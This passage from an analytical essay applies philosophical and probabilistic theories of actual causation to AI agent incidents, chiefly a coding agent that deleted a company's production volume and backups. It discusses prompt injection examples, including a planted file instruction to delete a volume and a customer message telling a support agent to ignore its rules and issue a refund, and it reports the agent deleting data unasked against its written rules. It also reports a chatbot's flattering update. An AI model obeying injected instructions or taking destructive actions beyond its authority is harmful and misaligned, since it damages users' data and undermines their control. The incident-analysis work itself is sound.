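
Suppose the user asks the agent to delete the volume, and the agent also reads a file in which an outsider has planted an instruction to delete it (prompt injection). The agent would have obeyed either one alone. U represents the user's request and I represents the injected instruction. Both equal 1, and the equation for the deletion is D = U or I.

If either instruction is removed, the other still leads to the deletion, so neither passes the but-for test. Under the original definition, one can suppose that the injected instruction was absent, and the deletion then depends on the user's request. The same reasoning applies with the two instructions swapped, so each is a cause. The modified definition does not allow that supposition, because the injected instruction was actually present (I = 1). Only changing both instructions prevents the deletion, so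 the pair is the cause and each instruction is part of it. Under the NESS test, each instruction is a cause because each was sufficient alone.

Halpern sees merit in both of his verdicts. Calling each instruction a cause is closer to ordinary speech. Calling only the pair a cause distinguishes this case from one in which the agent would act only if given both instructions, where each instruction would be a cause by itself. The philosopher Sander Beckers, in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, reports that Halpern repeatedly suggests counting any part of a cause as a cause. On that reading, each instruction is a cause under both the original and modified definitions.

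The definitions disagree in other cases because the original one allows far more imagined situations. In a version of one of Halpern's voting examples adapted to agents, 19 agents vote on whether to delete a volume, 17 for and 2 against. Under the original definition, each of the 17 votes is a cause of the deletion, and the two opposing votes are not. But if the agents can also vote to ask a person, and none of them do, the two opposing votes become causes of the deletion. This is because eight of the 17 could have voted to ask, making the count nine for deletion, two against and eight for asking. If one opponent had then also voted to ask, deletion and asking would have tied at nine votes each. Under the modified definition, any eight of the 17 votes together form a cause, since switching them would have given the other side a majority, and the opponents' votes are not part of any cause.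 That seems a much better result for a system in which agents vote.

Agents that act at the same moment cause a related difficulty. Karimian, Khan and Lespérance write in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* that earlier accounts of causes in action histories assumed one action at a time. Simultaneous moves add overdetermination to the usual problem of preemption. In their example, Suzy needs two throws to break a bottle and Billy needs one, and her second throw coincides with his only one. If the whole joint move at each moment counts as one action, the list of causes includes moves that did nothing, such as Billy's idling while Suzy picked up her stones. Karimian and colleagues therefore look for the smallest sets of moves that suffice for the outcome. For the two instructions, this approach would give two sets of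 one instruction each. The modified definition gives a single set containing both, because both would have to change to prevent the deletion.

### When one instruction outranks the other

Suppose instead that the system prompt contains an instruction to delete the volume and the user asks for the same thing. The agent would follow the system prompt if the two conflicted. Philosophers call this trumping. Their usual example is a soldier who hears a major and a sergeant shout the same order and would obey the major if the orders differed.

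People's intuitions about trumping differ because nothing interrupted the weaker instruction. In the late preemption example, A's request removed the volume before B's could. Here the agent received both instructions, and its action satisfied both. One can argue that the system prompt alone caused the deletion, because the agent would have followed it whatever the user said. One can also argue that this is ordinary overdetermination, because the instructions didn't conflict and so their rank played no role.

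The choice of model largely determines which view comes out. Let S stand for the system prompt's instruction and U for the user's. Here are three models:

- **No prohibition.** Each instruction is either present or absent, and D = S or U.
- **Possible prohibition.** The system prompt can order the deletion, forbid it or not mention it. The volume disappears if the system prompt orders it, or if the system prompt does not mention it and the user asks.
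- **Separate route.** An extra variable F is 1 if the agent acts on the user's request, which it does only when the system prompt gives no order. The equations are F = U and not S, and D = S or F.

| Model | But-for test | Original definition | Modified definition | NESS test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prohibition | Neither | Each | Only the pair | Each |
| Possible prohibition | System prompt | Each | System prompt | System prompt |
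| Separate route | Neither | System prompt | System prompt | System prompt |

Without a prohibition, the model has the same equation as for the user's request and the injected instruction, so it does not represent the difference in rank. If the model includes the possibility that the system prompt forbids the deletion, the system prompt becomes a but-for cause, since forbidding the deletion would have prevented it. The user's request is then not part of a cause under the modified definition, because the system prompt is a cause by itself and the pair is no longer minimal. The request also fails the NESS test, because it does not guarantee a deletion that the system prompt could forbid, and the actual system prompt was sufficient without it. The request is still a cause under the original definition, because there we can suppose that the system prompt was silent.

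The separate route turns trumping into late preemption, with F replacing HB. Halpern gets the same structure in his forest fire example by adding only one variable, for a fire started by the match alone. Under all three versions of his definition, only the lightning is then a cause, and he defends this result.

In another of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and another dumps 60, when 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the modified definition, only the larger polluter is a cause. Under the original definition, the smaller polluter is also a cause if the larger could have dumped between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if it could only have dumped 0 or 100. Halpern says the right answer isn't clear, and that the law would typically want to count the smaller polluter as a contributor. The trumping case has the same weakness, because the verdict on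 one party again depends on what the other could have done but didn't.

An investigator can get some evidence by giving the agent conflicting instructions. If the agent reliably obeys a system prompt that forbids deletions, the causal model that includes a possible prohibition describes it better than the one that doesn't. The separate route is harder to establish. A language model reads the system prompt and the user's request together, and there may be no point in its computation at which it sets the request aside. An investigator couldn't tell whether such a point exists from how the agent behaves when instructions conflict.

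### The NESS test and a counterfactual version

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test in the 1980s from earlier work by Hart and Honoré. Halpern objected in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that the test lacked a clear definition of "sufficient", and supplied one. Beckers (2020) rejects Halpern's version and two others in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*. Halpern's version, for example, gives the wrong answer when a backup does act. If a trainee assassin fails to shoot and her supervisor kills the victim instead, Halpern's version does not count the supervisor's shot as a cause, even though the death depends on it.

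Beckers's own version relies on Wright's later distinction between logical and causal sufficiency. Causal laws run in one direction, from conditions to consequences, and Beckers lets structural equations express them. In his version, C = c is a direct NESS cause of E = e if there is a set of other conditions, W = w, for which three things are true:

- C = c, W = w and E = e all actually hold.
- C = c and W = w together guarantee E = e through its equation, whatever values the other variables take.
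- W = w alone does not guarantee it.

Something is a NESS cause if a chain of direct NESS causes connects it to the outcome. Unlike the Halpern–Pearl definition, the test does not depend on what would have happened if the cause had been absent. According to Beckers, Wright himself is sceptical of formal accounts based on structural equations.

For the subagent that always obeys, the NESS test gives a better answer than the modified definition. The subagent's delete request was sufficient by itself, so it is a NESS cause, though it is not part of any cause under the modified definition.

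Beckers also describes a variant of the case in which A loads B's gun but C shoots the prisoner. In the variant, C shoots only because B does not. In an agent version, the first agent writes a deletion script, the second could run it but doesn't, and the third deletes the volume through the API because the second did nothing. The volume would have survived if the first agent had not written the script and the second had tried to run it, because the third would then not have deleted the volume. Neither change alone would have saved it, so writing the script is part of a cause under the modified definition. It isn't a cause under the NESS test, because the script could help to delete the volume only if somebody ran it, and nobody did.

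The test does worse with absences. Suppose that, in the example with competing requests, agent A had sent nothing and agent B had deleted the volume. A's inaction made HA equal 0. Together with B's request, this made HB equal 1, which deleted the volume. Each link is a direct NESS cause, and the test treats causation as transitive, so A's inaction counts as a cause of the deletion. Beckers calls the equivalent verdict about an assassin who does not shoot "absurd". Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, A's inaction is not a cause, because the volume would also have disappeared if A had sent its request, and no permitted freezing of variables changes that. Transitivity would also make a delete request that sets off a protective filter a cause of the volume's survival.

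Beckers's counterfactual NESS test, or CNESS, adds a requirement to exclude such cases. The cause must lead to the outcome along some path of variables, and some other value of the cause must not lead to the same outcome along that path or any part of it. A's inaction leads to the deletion through HA and HB. A's request would have led to the deletion through HA alone, which is part of the same path, so the inaction is not a cause. The API request with an unused fallback is a cause, because it led to the volume's deletion directly, whereas its absence would have led to the deletion through the command line. CNESS also gives the same results as the NESS test for the obedient subagent, the unused script and every entry in the tables above.

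The CNESS test has problems of its own. Suppose we add a variable N to the example of the user's request and the injected instruction, where N is the number of instructions to delete that the agent has received. The agent deletes the volume if N is at least 1, and N was in fact 2. Without the user's request, N would have been 1, and the volume would still have been deleted along the same path. The request therefore fails the CNESS test, and so does the injected instruction, so neither is a cause of the deletion. Under the original definition each is still a cause, and under the modified one the pair is. Halpern uses a voting machine example with the same equations to argue against an account by the philosopher Ned Hall, which also fails to count either vote as a cause.

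An extra variable can make the Halpern–Pearl definition give wrong answers too. In Hitchcock's example of the blocked rock, Suzy's throw becomes a cause of the window staying intact once the model has a variable for the rock's flight. If we keep the rock in flight but suppose that Suzy never threw it, Billy does not block it and the window breaks. The same happens in the filter example if the model has a variable for the request travelling to the server. CNESS does not help in that case, because without the request the volume would survive by a different path, through the absence of any request in transit. Beckers argues for CNESS from its handling of particular cases and its general properties, but these examples suggest that it requires as much care in choosing variables as the definitions it is meant to improve on.

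### What depends on the choice of definition

A list of actual causes can mislead someone who wants to prevent the next deletion. In the fallback case, the API request was a cause, but blocking the API would not have saved the volume, because the agent would have used the command line. The repair has to remove something that both routes need, such as the token's authority. In the case with two instructions, the modified definition is more informative than the original. It counts the pair, rather than either instruction alone, as a cause, which implies that a defence against prompt injection would not have prevented this deletion by itself. An engineer who reads only that the injected instruction was "a cause" could easily assume that such a defence would have been enough.

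The choice of test also matters for blame. Whoever planted the injected instruction could use the but-for test as a defence, since the user had asked for the deletion anyway. Under the other tests, the instruction is a cause or part of one, as long as the causal model gives it the same priority as the user's request. But developers often want agents to rank a user's request above text found in a file. If the causal model includes that ranking and the possibility that the user had forbidden the deletion, the planted instruction is no longer even part of a cause under the modified definition, although the run itself is the same. The attacker may still deserve blame for trying, but an investigator who writes that the attack "played no causal role" should say that this depends on the ranking.

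The verdicts also require different evidence. An agent's log does not show a fallback that the agent never used, so an investigator has to find out what the agent would have done after an error, perhaps by rerunning the task with the API blocked. If the agent then deletes the volume from the command line, that confirms the fallback exists. It does not rule out the original API request as a cause, although a reader who knows only the but-for test could think it does.

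Hitchcock concludes that neither Pearl's definitions nor any later one matches all our judgments, and he suggests that actual causation may be partly subjective, like justice. But he points out that a causal model can be used to predict the effects of interventions without any definition of actual cause. An investigator can therefore report those predictions separately from the verdict, so that people who disagree about which instruction was "the cause" can still agree on the predictions. For the user's request and the injected instruction, the investigator would report that the volume would still have disappeared if only one of them had been removed, but would have survived if both had been.

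## When the agent's action was partly chance

The equations so far imply that the same agent in the same situation always does the same thing, but language models usually don't work that way. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it gives every possible token a probability, and a program called the sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to a deletion in one run and a harmless question in the next.

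Chance is a problem for the Halpern–Pearl definition, because in a deterministic model the context determines everything else. Beckers (2025) points out in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* that if the same experiment in the same context gives two different results, a researcher who assumes determinism has to conclude that she made a mistake. Under the same assumption, an engineer who gives an agent the same prompt twice and sees only one deletion has to conclude that she failed to hold something constant, most obviously the sampler's random draw.

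### Same draws or fresh draws

Let M be 1 if the credentials don't match, D be 1 if the agent deletes the volume, and U stand for all the sampler's draws during the run. The equation is then D = f(M, U). Once U is fixed, M determines D, so the model is deterministic again. U belongs to the context, like the data centre's power supply.

The question "Would the agent have deleted the volume without the mismatch?" now has two meanings. An investigator can set M to 0 and keep the sampler's original draws, which gives a yes or a no, or set M to 0 and let the sampler draw again, which gives a probability.

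Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, compared regenerating text with fresh random draws and with the original ones. Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small open model, had written a sad story about a Captain Lyra. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model generate the rest again. With fresh draws, the new story diverged from the old one after a few words. With the original draws, the next sentence was identical, but the story ended happily. The researchers also replaced single tokens in answers to 2,000 questions, twice per answer. In both models they tested, the text that followed was closer to the original on average when they kept the draws.

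Reusing the random seed does not guarantee the same draws at the same positions in the text. A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, and if the new input has a different number of tokens, those numbers no longer line up with the same positions. Chatzi and colleagues avoid this by storing the state of the random number generator at every position. For cases where nobody stored it, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) gives a method for inferring draws that could have produced the observed text. Many different draws could have produced that text, so the answer is then a probability, even when the question is what would have happened with the same draws. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which a customer such as PocketOS may not be able to get.

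### The answer depends on the sampler

Keeping the draws fixed does not settle the matter, because a sampler can turn random numbers into tokens in more than one way. Take an invented agent that deletes the volume in 4% of runs with the credential mismatch and in 0.1% of runs without it. Suppose its decision depends on a single random number between 0 and 1. Here are two possible samplers:

- **Sampler 1** deletes if the number is below 0.04 with the mismatch, or below 0.001 without it.
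- **Sampler 2** deletes if the number is below 0.04 with the mismatch, or above 0.999 without it.

Both samplers produce the same deletion rates, so no amount of counting deletions could tell them apart. But if the number was 0.0005, the agent would have deleted the volume anyway under sampler 1 but not under sampler 2. Chatzi and colleagues point out that, in general, token probabilities alone do not determine what the model would have written.

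They choose the Gumbel-max sampler, which adds a separate random number, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. This reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. It also has counterfactual stability, which means that another token can replace the chosen one only if its probability has risen relative to the chosen one's. In their example, token A has probability 0.6, token B has 0.4, and the sampler picks A. If an intervention raises A to 0.7 and lowers B to 0.3, the same random numbers must give A again.

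Chatzi and colleagues cite an argument by Haugh and Singal that the stability assumption needs support from knowledge of the particular application. Stability may also fail when a sampler discards the least likely tokens before drawing, as is common. A more basic problem for a deployed agent is that the code of the provider's sampler determines what the same random draws would have produced. If that sampler doesn't use Gumbel-max, a Gumbel-max answer describes a different sampler with the same probabilities.

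The choice can favour one side of a dispute. According to *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), Gumbel-max counterfactuals always raise the probability of the token the model actually produced. If the invented agent's decision is a single yes-or-no choice, Gumbel-max behaves like sampler 1. Given that the agent did delete the volume, the chance that it would have done so without the mismatch is 0.001/0.04, or 2.5%, compared with 0.1% for a fresh draw. Gumbel-max therefore favours the argument that the deletion would have happened anyway.

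Keeping the same random draws also lets trivial details pass the but-for test. Chatzi and colleagues found that a captain's name affected whether her story ended happily, and they saw similar changes when they renamed the ship or removed the adjective "trusty". In an agent run, the volume might have survived if the user had left out the word "please". That word would then be a but-for cause of the deletion under those draws, but banning it would not prevent the next deletion.

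### The probability of necessity

An investigator who has no record of the draws can still ask how likely it is that the mismatch made the difference. The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred:

PN = P(D would have been 0 if M had been 0 | M = 1 and D = 1)

Suppose the invented agent runs 100,000 times with the mismatch, and 4,000 of those runs end in a deletion. Without the mismatch, about 100 of the same runs would have ended in a deletion. Even if all 100 are among the 4,000, the other 3,900 deletions would not have happened without the mismatch. PN is therefore at least 3,900/4,000, which is 1 − 0.001/0.04 = 0.975.

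More generally, if p is the deletion rate with the candidate cause and q the rate without it, then

max(0, 1 − q/p) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − q)/p).

Tian and Pearl published bounds of this kind in 2000. In the example the upper bound is 1, so PN lies between 0.975 and 1.

A rare act can thus have an almost certain cause. The agent deletes the volume in only 4% of runs with the mismatch, but when it does, the mismatch was almost certainly necessary. The probability of sufficiency is low, about 4%. This is the probability that adding the mismatch to a run with neither mismatch nor deletion would have led to a deletion.

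The bounds require exogeneity, which here means that whatever produced the mismatch did not also affect the agent's tendency to delete things. An experimenter can ensure this by adding the mismatch to runs at random. Someone comparing customer logs can't assume it, because a badly kept project may have both more mismatches and more stray access tokens. The run under investigation must also resemble the runs used to estimate the rates.

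PN equals its lower bound if we also assume monotonicity, meaning that the mismatch never prevents a deletion that would otherwise have happened. This assumption could be false, since an error message might make an agent stop and ask when it would otherwise have deleted something.

PN is a probabilistic but-for test, so it has the same trouble with backup causes. Urbaniak and colleagues point out that PN has no witness mechanism, so in their bank example it gives Alice's credit, which the bank never checked, about as much responsibility as her gender. An API request with a completely reliable command-line fallback has a PN of 0, even though the request deleted the volume.

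### Chance inside the equations

Treating the draws as a background variable follows Pearl's general strategy of making any probabilistic model deterministic by adding unobserved variables that settle every outcome. The statistician Philip Dawid objects that in many cases nothing real corresponds to these variables, and that counterfactuals are then meaningless. Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, looks for a middle way by letting an equation allow several values. His example is a patient who received no treatment and did not recover. A deterministic model has to settle whether treatment would have cured her, while his model allows that she might or might not have recovered with treatment.

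What actually happened still limits the possibilities in Beckers's models, because an equation's result can change only if its inputs do. Suppose an investigator of the PocketOS deletion imagines that the backups were on another volume. If the agent never read where the backups were, it still sends the request and the volume is still deleted. If she instead imagines that there was no mismatch, the agent reads something different and could decide differently. Chance therefore doesn't change the earlier verdicts on the backups or on a confirmation step that only a person can answer, because both come into play after the agent's decision. It does matter for the mismatch, the prompt and the written rules.

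When the equations carry probabilities, this amounts to a new random draw. For the invented agent, the probability of necessity (PN) becomes 1 − q, or 0.999. The table compares this with the two samplers for three deletion rates without the candidate cause, while the deletion rate with the cause stays at 4%.

| How the agent decides | PN if the rate without it is 0.1% | 3% | 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
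| Sampler 1, same draw | 0.975 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Sampler 2, same draw | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fresh draw | 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The methods nearly agree when the candidate raises the deletion rate from 0.1% to 4%, but disagree badly when it hardly raises the rate. In the last column, the candidate does not change the deletion rate, yet a fresh draw gives it a PN of 0.96, only because deletions are rare. An investigator who reports a PN should therefore also report the deletion rates with and without the candidate.

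In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) defends treating the two draws as independent when a model is causally complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing that further influences its variables. He thinks people can establish completeness for systems they have built, including AI systems. But the state of the random number generator is a real cause of each token, so a model that omits it seems incomplete by his standard. Beckers also accepts Pearl's method when the background variables are real. The same-draw answer is therefore better supported if a provider has logged the generator's state and knows its own sampler.

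Other hidden factors can matter too. Suppose one machine in a thousand holds an old script that makes the agent delete the volume with or without the mismatch, and on all other machines the agent deletes it only when the mismatch is present. Then 2.5% of the deletions with the mismatch would have happened anyway, and the right figure is 0.975 even with fresh draws.

Beckers's definition of actual cause for these models requires only that the outcome might have been different without the cause. He handles backup causes by replacing an arrow in the causal graph with chance. In the earlier example, two agents' delete requests compete, and A's arrives first. If we remove the arrow that runs from the success of B's request to the deletion, the volume might have survived without A's request, so A's request is a cause. B's request is not a cause, because removing that arrow disconnects it from the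 deletion.

Requiring only that the agent might have acted differently is a weak test when the agent is a language model. The agent reads its entire prompt, so every word arguably has an arrow to the decision in the causal graph. If the agent might not have deleted the volume without the word "please" in its prompt, then "please" was an actual cause of the deletion. A modeller can avoid this result by leaving such words out of the graph, but she needs a reason, and she could get one by comparing deletion rates with and without them.

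In *Reasoning About Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains*, Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv (2025) place chance in the environment, which determines the reaction to each action the agent chooses. In their example, a robot moves between locations, and entering a risky one may or may not make it vulnerable. If the log records the reactions, a deterministic definition works unchanged. The move during which the robot became vulnerable is a cause, and so is the earlier move that put it within reach of the risky location. If the log records only the robot's actions, an action "certainly causes" the effect when it is a cause under every possible series of reactions, and "possibly causes" it when it is a cause under some of them. The number of series grows exponentially with the number of uncertain actions, so Khan and colleagues develop a way to reason backwards from the effect instead of checking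 each series.

This framework takes the agent's choice of action as given, so it suits an API that sometimes times out better than it suits a sampler. Khan and colleagues look for the action that made the effect true and for earlier actions that made that one possible, which is a different task from calculating the probability of necessity. On this approach, the delete request caused the deletion, regardless of what a second draw would have produced. They object that it is unclear how to represent things like the order of events in Beckers's models, which is a serious limitation for anyone working from an agent's log.

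### "We reran it and it behaved"

If a developer reruns the same task after an incident and the agent behaves well, that is only weak evidence that the model was not at fault. If the true deletion rate is 4%, a single rerun will finish without the deletion 96% of the time, and ten reruns will all do so about 66% of the time. The developer would need 74 clean reruns in a row to rule out a rate of 4% or more with 95% confidence.

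Even an accurate rate would not answer the question about the original run. Beckers makes this point against a rival logic by Fausto Barbero. Alice flips a coin and it lands heads. In Barbero's logic, these facts do not imply that the coin would have landed heads if she had flipped it. Beckers replies that Barbero is predicting Alice's next flip instead of describing the one she made. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023), which develops Barbero's approach, acknowledges that the two approaches define counterfactuals differently and suggests that Beckers's may be closer to Lewis's. Whichever logic is better, a rerun with fresh draws is a new trial, like Alice's next flip.

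If everything except the draws was the same, a clean rerun shows that the inputs did not force the agent to delete the volume, so the draws made a difference. A modeller who moves the draws out of the context and gives them an endogenous variable can then count them as a but-for cause. The mismatch is still a cause too, just as the arsonist's match is still a cause when the forest needs both the match and the lightning to burn.

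A single rerun without the mismatch is no more decisive. Beckers compares two patients who do not recover, one given an unusual treatment and the other given the usual one. We know that the first patient did not recover with the unusual treatment, but the second might have. Similarly, a rerun that was clean without the mismatch could easily have been clean with it too.

The same arithmetic applies to a developer who rewrites the prompt after a deletion and tries the task once more. If the old prompt had a deletion rate of 4%, the new one will probably pass even if the rewrite changed nothing. To show with 95% confidence that the new prompt's rate is below 0.1%, she would need about 3,000 runs without a deletion.

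## Prompts, tools and training as causes

To compare deletion rates with and without a candidate cause, an investigator has to specify what the alternative is. For the credential mismatch, the only alternative is matching credentials. But a prompt could be missing, reworded or stricter, and a company could train a model in many ways, so whether the prompt or the training caused the deletion depends on which alternative the investigator chooses.

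### A cause rather than what?

The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer holds that every causal claim involves alternatives. Weber and De Bal quote his formula, "c rather than C\* causes e rather than E\*", in which C\* and E\* are sets of events that could have happened instead. On this view, "the prompt caused the deletion" is incomplete until someone says what the prompt would otherwise have been. Schaffer argues in *Contrastive Causation in the Law* (2011) that courts already reason this way. They compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had acted lawfully, rather than just imagining the act away.

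The Halpern–Pearl definition is easier to satisfy, because AC2 requires only one alternative value that would have prevented the outcome. Suppose the agent would still have deleted the volume after a paraphrase of the user's request, but not after the same request with a ban on deletions. The actual request then counts as a cause because adding the ban would have prevented the deletion, but this verdict doesn't show that rephrasing would not have helped. *Causation and contrast classes* defends a stricter rule, on which a causal claim is well defined only if all the alternatives would have changed the outcome in the relevant way, or none would. An investigator can satisfy this rule by naming one alternative at a time.

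The effect also needs a contrast. The agent's decision to delete rather than ask explains why there was a deletion rather than none, but not why the deletion was permanent rather than reversible, because asking would have led to no deletion of either kind. The deletion was permanent because the API deleted the volume at once rather than after 48 hours.

### Prompts

Prompts are the easiest candidate causes to vary. Shah's replay method, for example, lets an investigator edit the history that the agent reads or replace a single tool result. The hard part is choosing the replacement. Removing the user's whole request is a poor test because an agent without a task does nothing, so the request would count as a cause of everything the agent did.

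In Shah's example, a customer's message to a support agent contains an injected command to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order and issues the refund. It would not have done so without the message, but that would also be true if the message were an honest refund request. Rerunning the agent with only the injected command removed shows whether it would have issued the refund in response to the rest of the message.

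An investigator has similar choices with the credential mismatch at PocketOS. She could replace the error with a successful login to learn whether the mismatch mattered at all, or with an error telling the agent to contact the owner to learn whether the wording mattered. If the agent still deleted the volume in the second test but not in the first, a better error message would not fix the problem.

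Sometimes a recent change suggests which alternative to compare a possible cause with. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how xAI modified the system prompt of its chatbot Grok in May 2025 to require a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The natural alternative here is the previous prompt.

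The analysis differs for a safety rule that was present but failed. Let W be 1 if a written rule forbids the deletion, E be 1 if software outside the model enforces written rules, D be 1 if the agent sends the request, and V be 1 if the volume is deleted. Then V = D × (1 − W × E). Suppose that W = 1, E = 0 and D = 1, so V = 1. Setting W to 0 leaves V at 1 for every choice of witness, so the rule is not a cause of the deletion. Setting E to 1 changes V to 0, so the lack of enforcement is a cause.

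This equation takes the request as given, but a rule can also affect whether the agent sends it. Rules normally make such requests rarer, though some backfire. For example, an agent might read an instruction to clean up broken resources as permission to delete them. Rerunning the agent with and without the rule could reveal this effect.

The wording of a rule can be a cause of an agent's action even if the presence of the rule is not. One rule at PocketOS banned destructive git commands, not all deletions that the user had not asked for. The agent might have obeyed the broader ban, but this is doubtful because, by its own account, it clearly broke the rule against guessing.

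### Tools and permissions

A permission is an enabling condition, which makes an act possible without giving the agent a reason to perform it. Formal tests that use only the equations cannot distinguish the token's authority from the delete request, because the deletion model multiplies the two variables and swapping them leaves the equation unchanged. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, call this the problem of isomorphism.

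Many philosophers see no problem in counting background conditions as causes. Halpern and Hitchcock quote John Stuart Mill, who thought the real cause was the whole set of conditions, and David Lewis, who called singling one out "invidious discrimination". The legal scholars Hart and Honoré disagreed. According to Lipton's *Causation Outside the Law*, they claimed that the line between causes and "mere conditions" is often a matter of fact rather than legal policy.

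Summaries of the PocketOS incident differ in what they treat as a cause. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". The AI Incident Database also mentions the token's broad scope.

Whether the token merely enabled the deletion is partly an empirical question, because finding a token may prompt an agent to use it. The token's presence in a readable file could therefore have prompted the delete request. Its authority probably could not have, since the agent is unlikely to have had information about what the token authorized. An investigator could test this by rerunning the agent with a token that has no authority in the same file. If the agent still sent the delete request, the original token's authority was only an enabling condition.

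The contrast also determines whose conduct is at issue. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes Crane as saying that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. If that is true, and the agent would not have found another way to carry out the deletion, Railway's failure to warn him is a cause of it. The evidence that PocketOS would not have stored the token is Crane's word. *Empty Pockets* mainly faults PocketOS for keeping the token in its code.

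Engineers often fix permissions first, even when they blame the agent. Abdelwahab writes that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step" towards fixing an unrelated problem, but the repairs he describes are to Railway's API and backups. Railway could change those within days, but it had no control over the model's training or Cursor's prompt. Permissions are also more reliable than prompts, because they apply whatever the model decides.

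The new delay also protects customers from mistakes by people and scripts. Railway's API had handled the agent's request as it would have handled one from an automated deployment script. But a quick, broadly useful repair may not address the most important cause, so the order of repairs is weak evidence of the causes' relative importance.

### Training

Without training, there would have been no agent and no delete request. Training therefore passes the simple but-for test as a cause of everything a model does, including in runs where nothing goes wrong.

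The law of negligence has a similar distinction. A speeding driver is liable only if obeying the speed limit would have prevented the accident. Shavell (2024), in *An Alternative to the Basic Causal Requirement for Liability*, proposes asking instead whether the accident would have happened if he had not been driving at all. He argues that the usual requirement can be hard to prove, which weakens the deterrent against negligence. His proposal may make a good liability rule, but a comparison with not driving does not show what effect the speed had. Similarly, a comparison with no training does not show what was wrong with the training.

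More specific contrasts are informative. In the table, fine-tuning means further training to adapt a model that has already learned from a large body of text. A reward is a score that the training teaches the model to increase.

| This training rather than… | Possible test | What a different result would show |
|---|---|---|
| No training | None needed | Only that the deletion required an agent |
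| Another company's training | Run that company's model | The choice of model mattered |
| The same training without the last fine-tuning stage | Run the version saved before that stage | That stage mattered |
| Training with a reward that penalises unrequested deletions | Retrain with that reward | The reward mattered |
| The same training without certain examples | Retrain, or estimate the effect | Those examples mattered |

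Even a developer with full access can find these questions hard. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Comparison with the previous version shows that the update was clearly a cause of the change, but it was less clear which part of the update was responsible. Ezell and colleagues report OpenAI's hypothesis that several changes that had each seemed to be an improvement may together have contributed to the flattery. If that is right, testing each change alone would have missed the problem.

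Swapping the model gives a probability that the difference between the two models was necessary for a single action. The invented agent deletes the volume in 4% of runs with the credential mismatch. Suppose the version saved before its last fine-tuning stage does so in 0.5%. The probability that the last stage was necessary for a given deletion is then at least 1 − 0.005/0.04, or 87.5%. If the 0.5% came from another company's model, the arithmetic would be the same, but the result would apply to the choice of one product over the other. It would not show which part of the training mattered, because two companies' models differ in their data, size and methods all at once.

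The timing of the swap also matters. Shah's method can replace the model from a chosen step onward. If the new model takes over just before the delete request, its history already includes the agent's search for a token, so the result shows only whether the new model would have sent the request from there. Finding out whether it would have searched for a token at all requires a swap at the beginning.

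Training-data attribution looks for the examples behind a particular output. The direct method is to remove some examples, train the model again and see whether the output becomes less likely. Because retraining a large model is so expensive, researchers often use approximations such as influence functions. For a recorded action *a* in context *s*, removing one example *z* from *n* training examples changes the logarithm of the action's probability by approximately

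(1/n) ∇log p(a | s)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here L(z) is the model's training error on the example, and each ∇ is a gradient, which describes how a quantity responds to small changes in the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. A negative result means the action would have been less likely without the example.

This method addresses one action in its exact context, unlike a comparison of average behaviour. But it gives a change in probability, which does not settle whether the agent would have acted differently. It also holds the context fixed, although different training could have changed the agent's earlier steps too. If thousands of examples taught the model to keep going after an error, removing any one of them would change almost nothing. This is another case of overdetermination, so the investigator would have to remove the examples as a group.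 In the PocketOS case, only Anthropic could attempt any of this, since outsiders have neither the model's parameters nor its training data.

### Triggering and structuring causes

A distinction by the philosopher Fred Dretske helps explain why training seems to be a different kind of cause from an error message. *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (Dretske, 2004) defines a triggering cause as an event that comes before the effect and that the effect regularly follows. A structuring cause is whatever makes the trigger produce that effect. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are structuring causes.

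The deletion involved two such links. If the mismatch triggered the delete request, the model's training and system prompt were structuring causes of that link. The request then triggered the loss of the volume, and the structuring causes of this second link were the design of Railway's API and whatever gave the token its authority. A question about "the cause" can therefore have several good answers, depending on which link it concerns and whether it is about the trigger or the structuring causes.

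In a structural causal model, a trigger is usually the value of a variable, while a structuring cause helps explain why an equation has its form. *Local Causal Reasoning in Multiagent Systems*, by Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym, allows interventions that replace a rule instead of setting a value. The modeller must declare which replacements are admissible, and the framework records which agents may change which components. For the deletion, Anthropic could replace the rule that determines what the AI model does, and Railway could replace the rule that determines how the API responds. The ordinary definition can also handle such changes by adding a variable that switches between rules, but Chakraborty and colleagues object that this obscures which part of the system has changed.

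Dretske's distinction fits agents imperfectly. The invented agent deletes the volume in only 4% of runs with the mismatch, so the mismatch triggers the deletion only in combination with the sampler's draws. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) also reports critics' complaint that Dretske had explained why one type of mental state causes one type of movement, when they wanted to know about the single case. Similarly, training may explain why this model tends to react to errors by deleting things, but calling it a structuring cause does not establish that different training would have prevented this deletion. To establish that, the investigator still needs a specific contrast.

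### Ranking causes by normality

The formal tests leave a long list of causes, but people usually name one. Halpern and Hitchcock explain this by adding a ranking of normality to the 2005 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition. They say a similar addition would work for other definitions.

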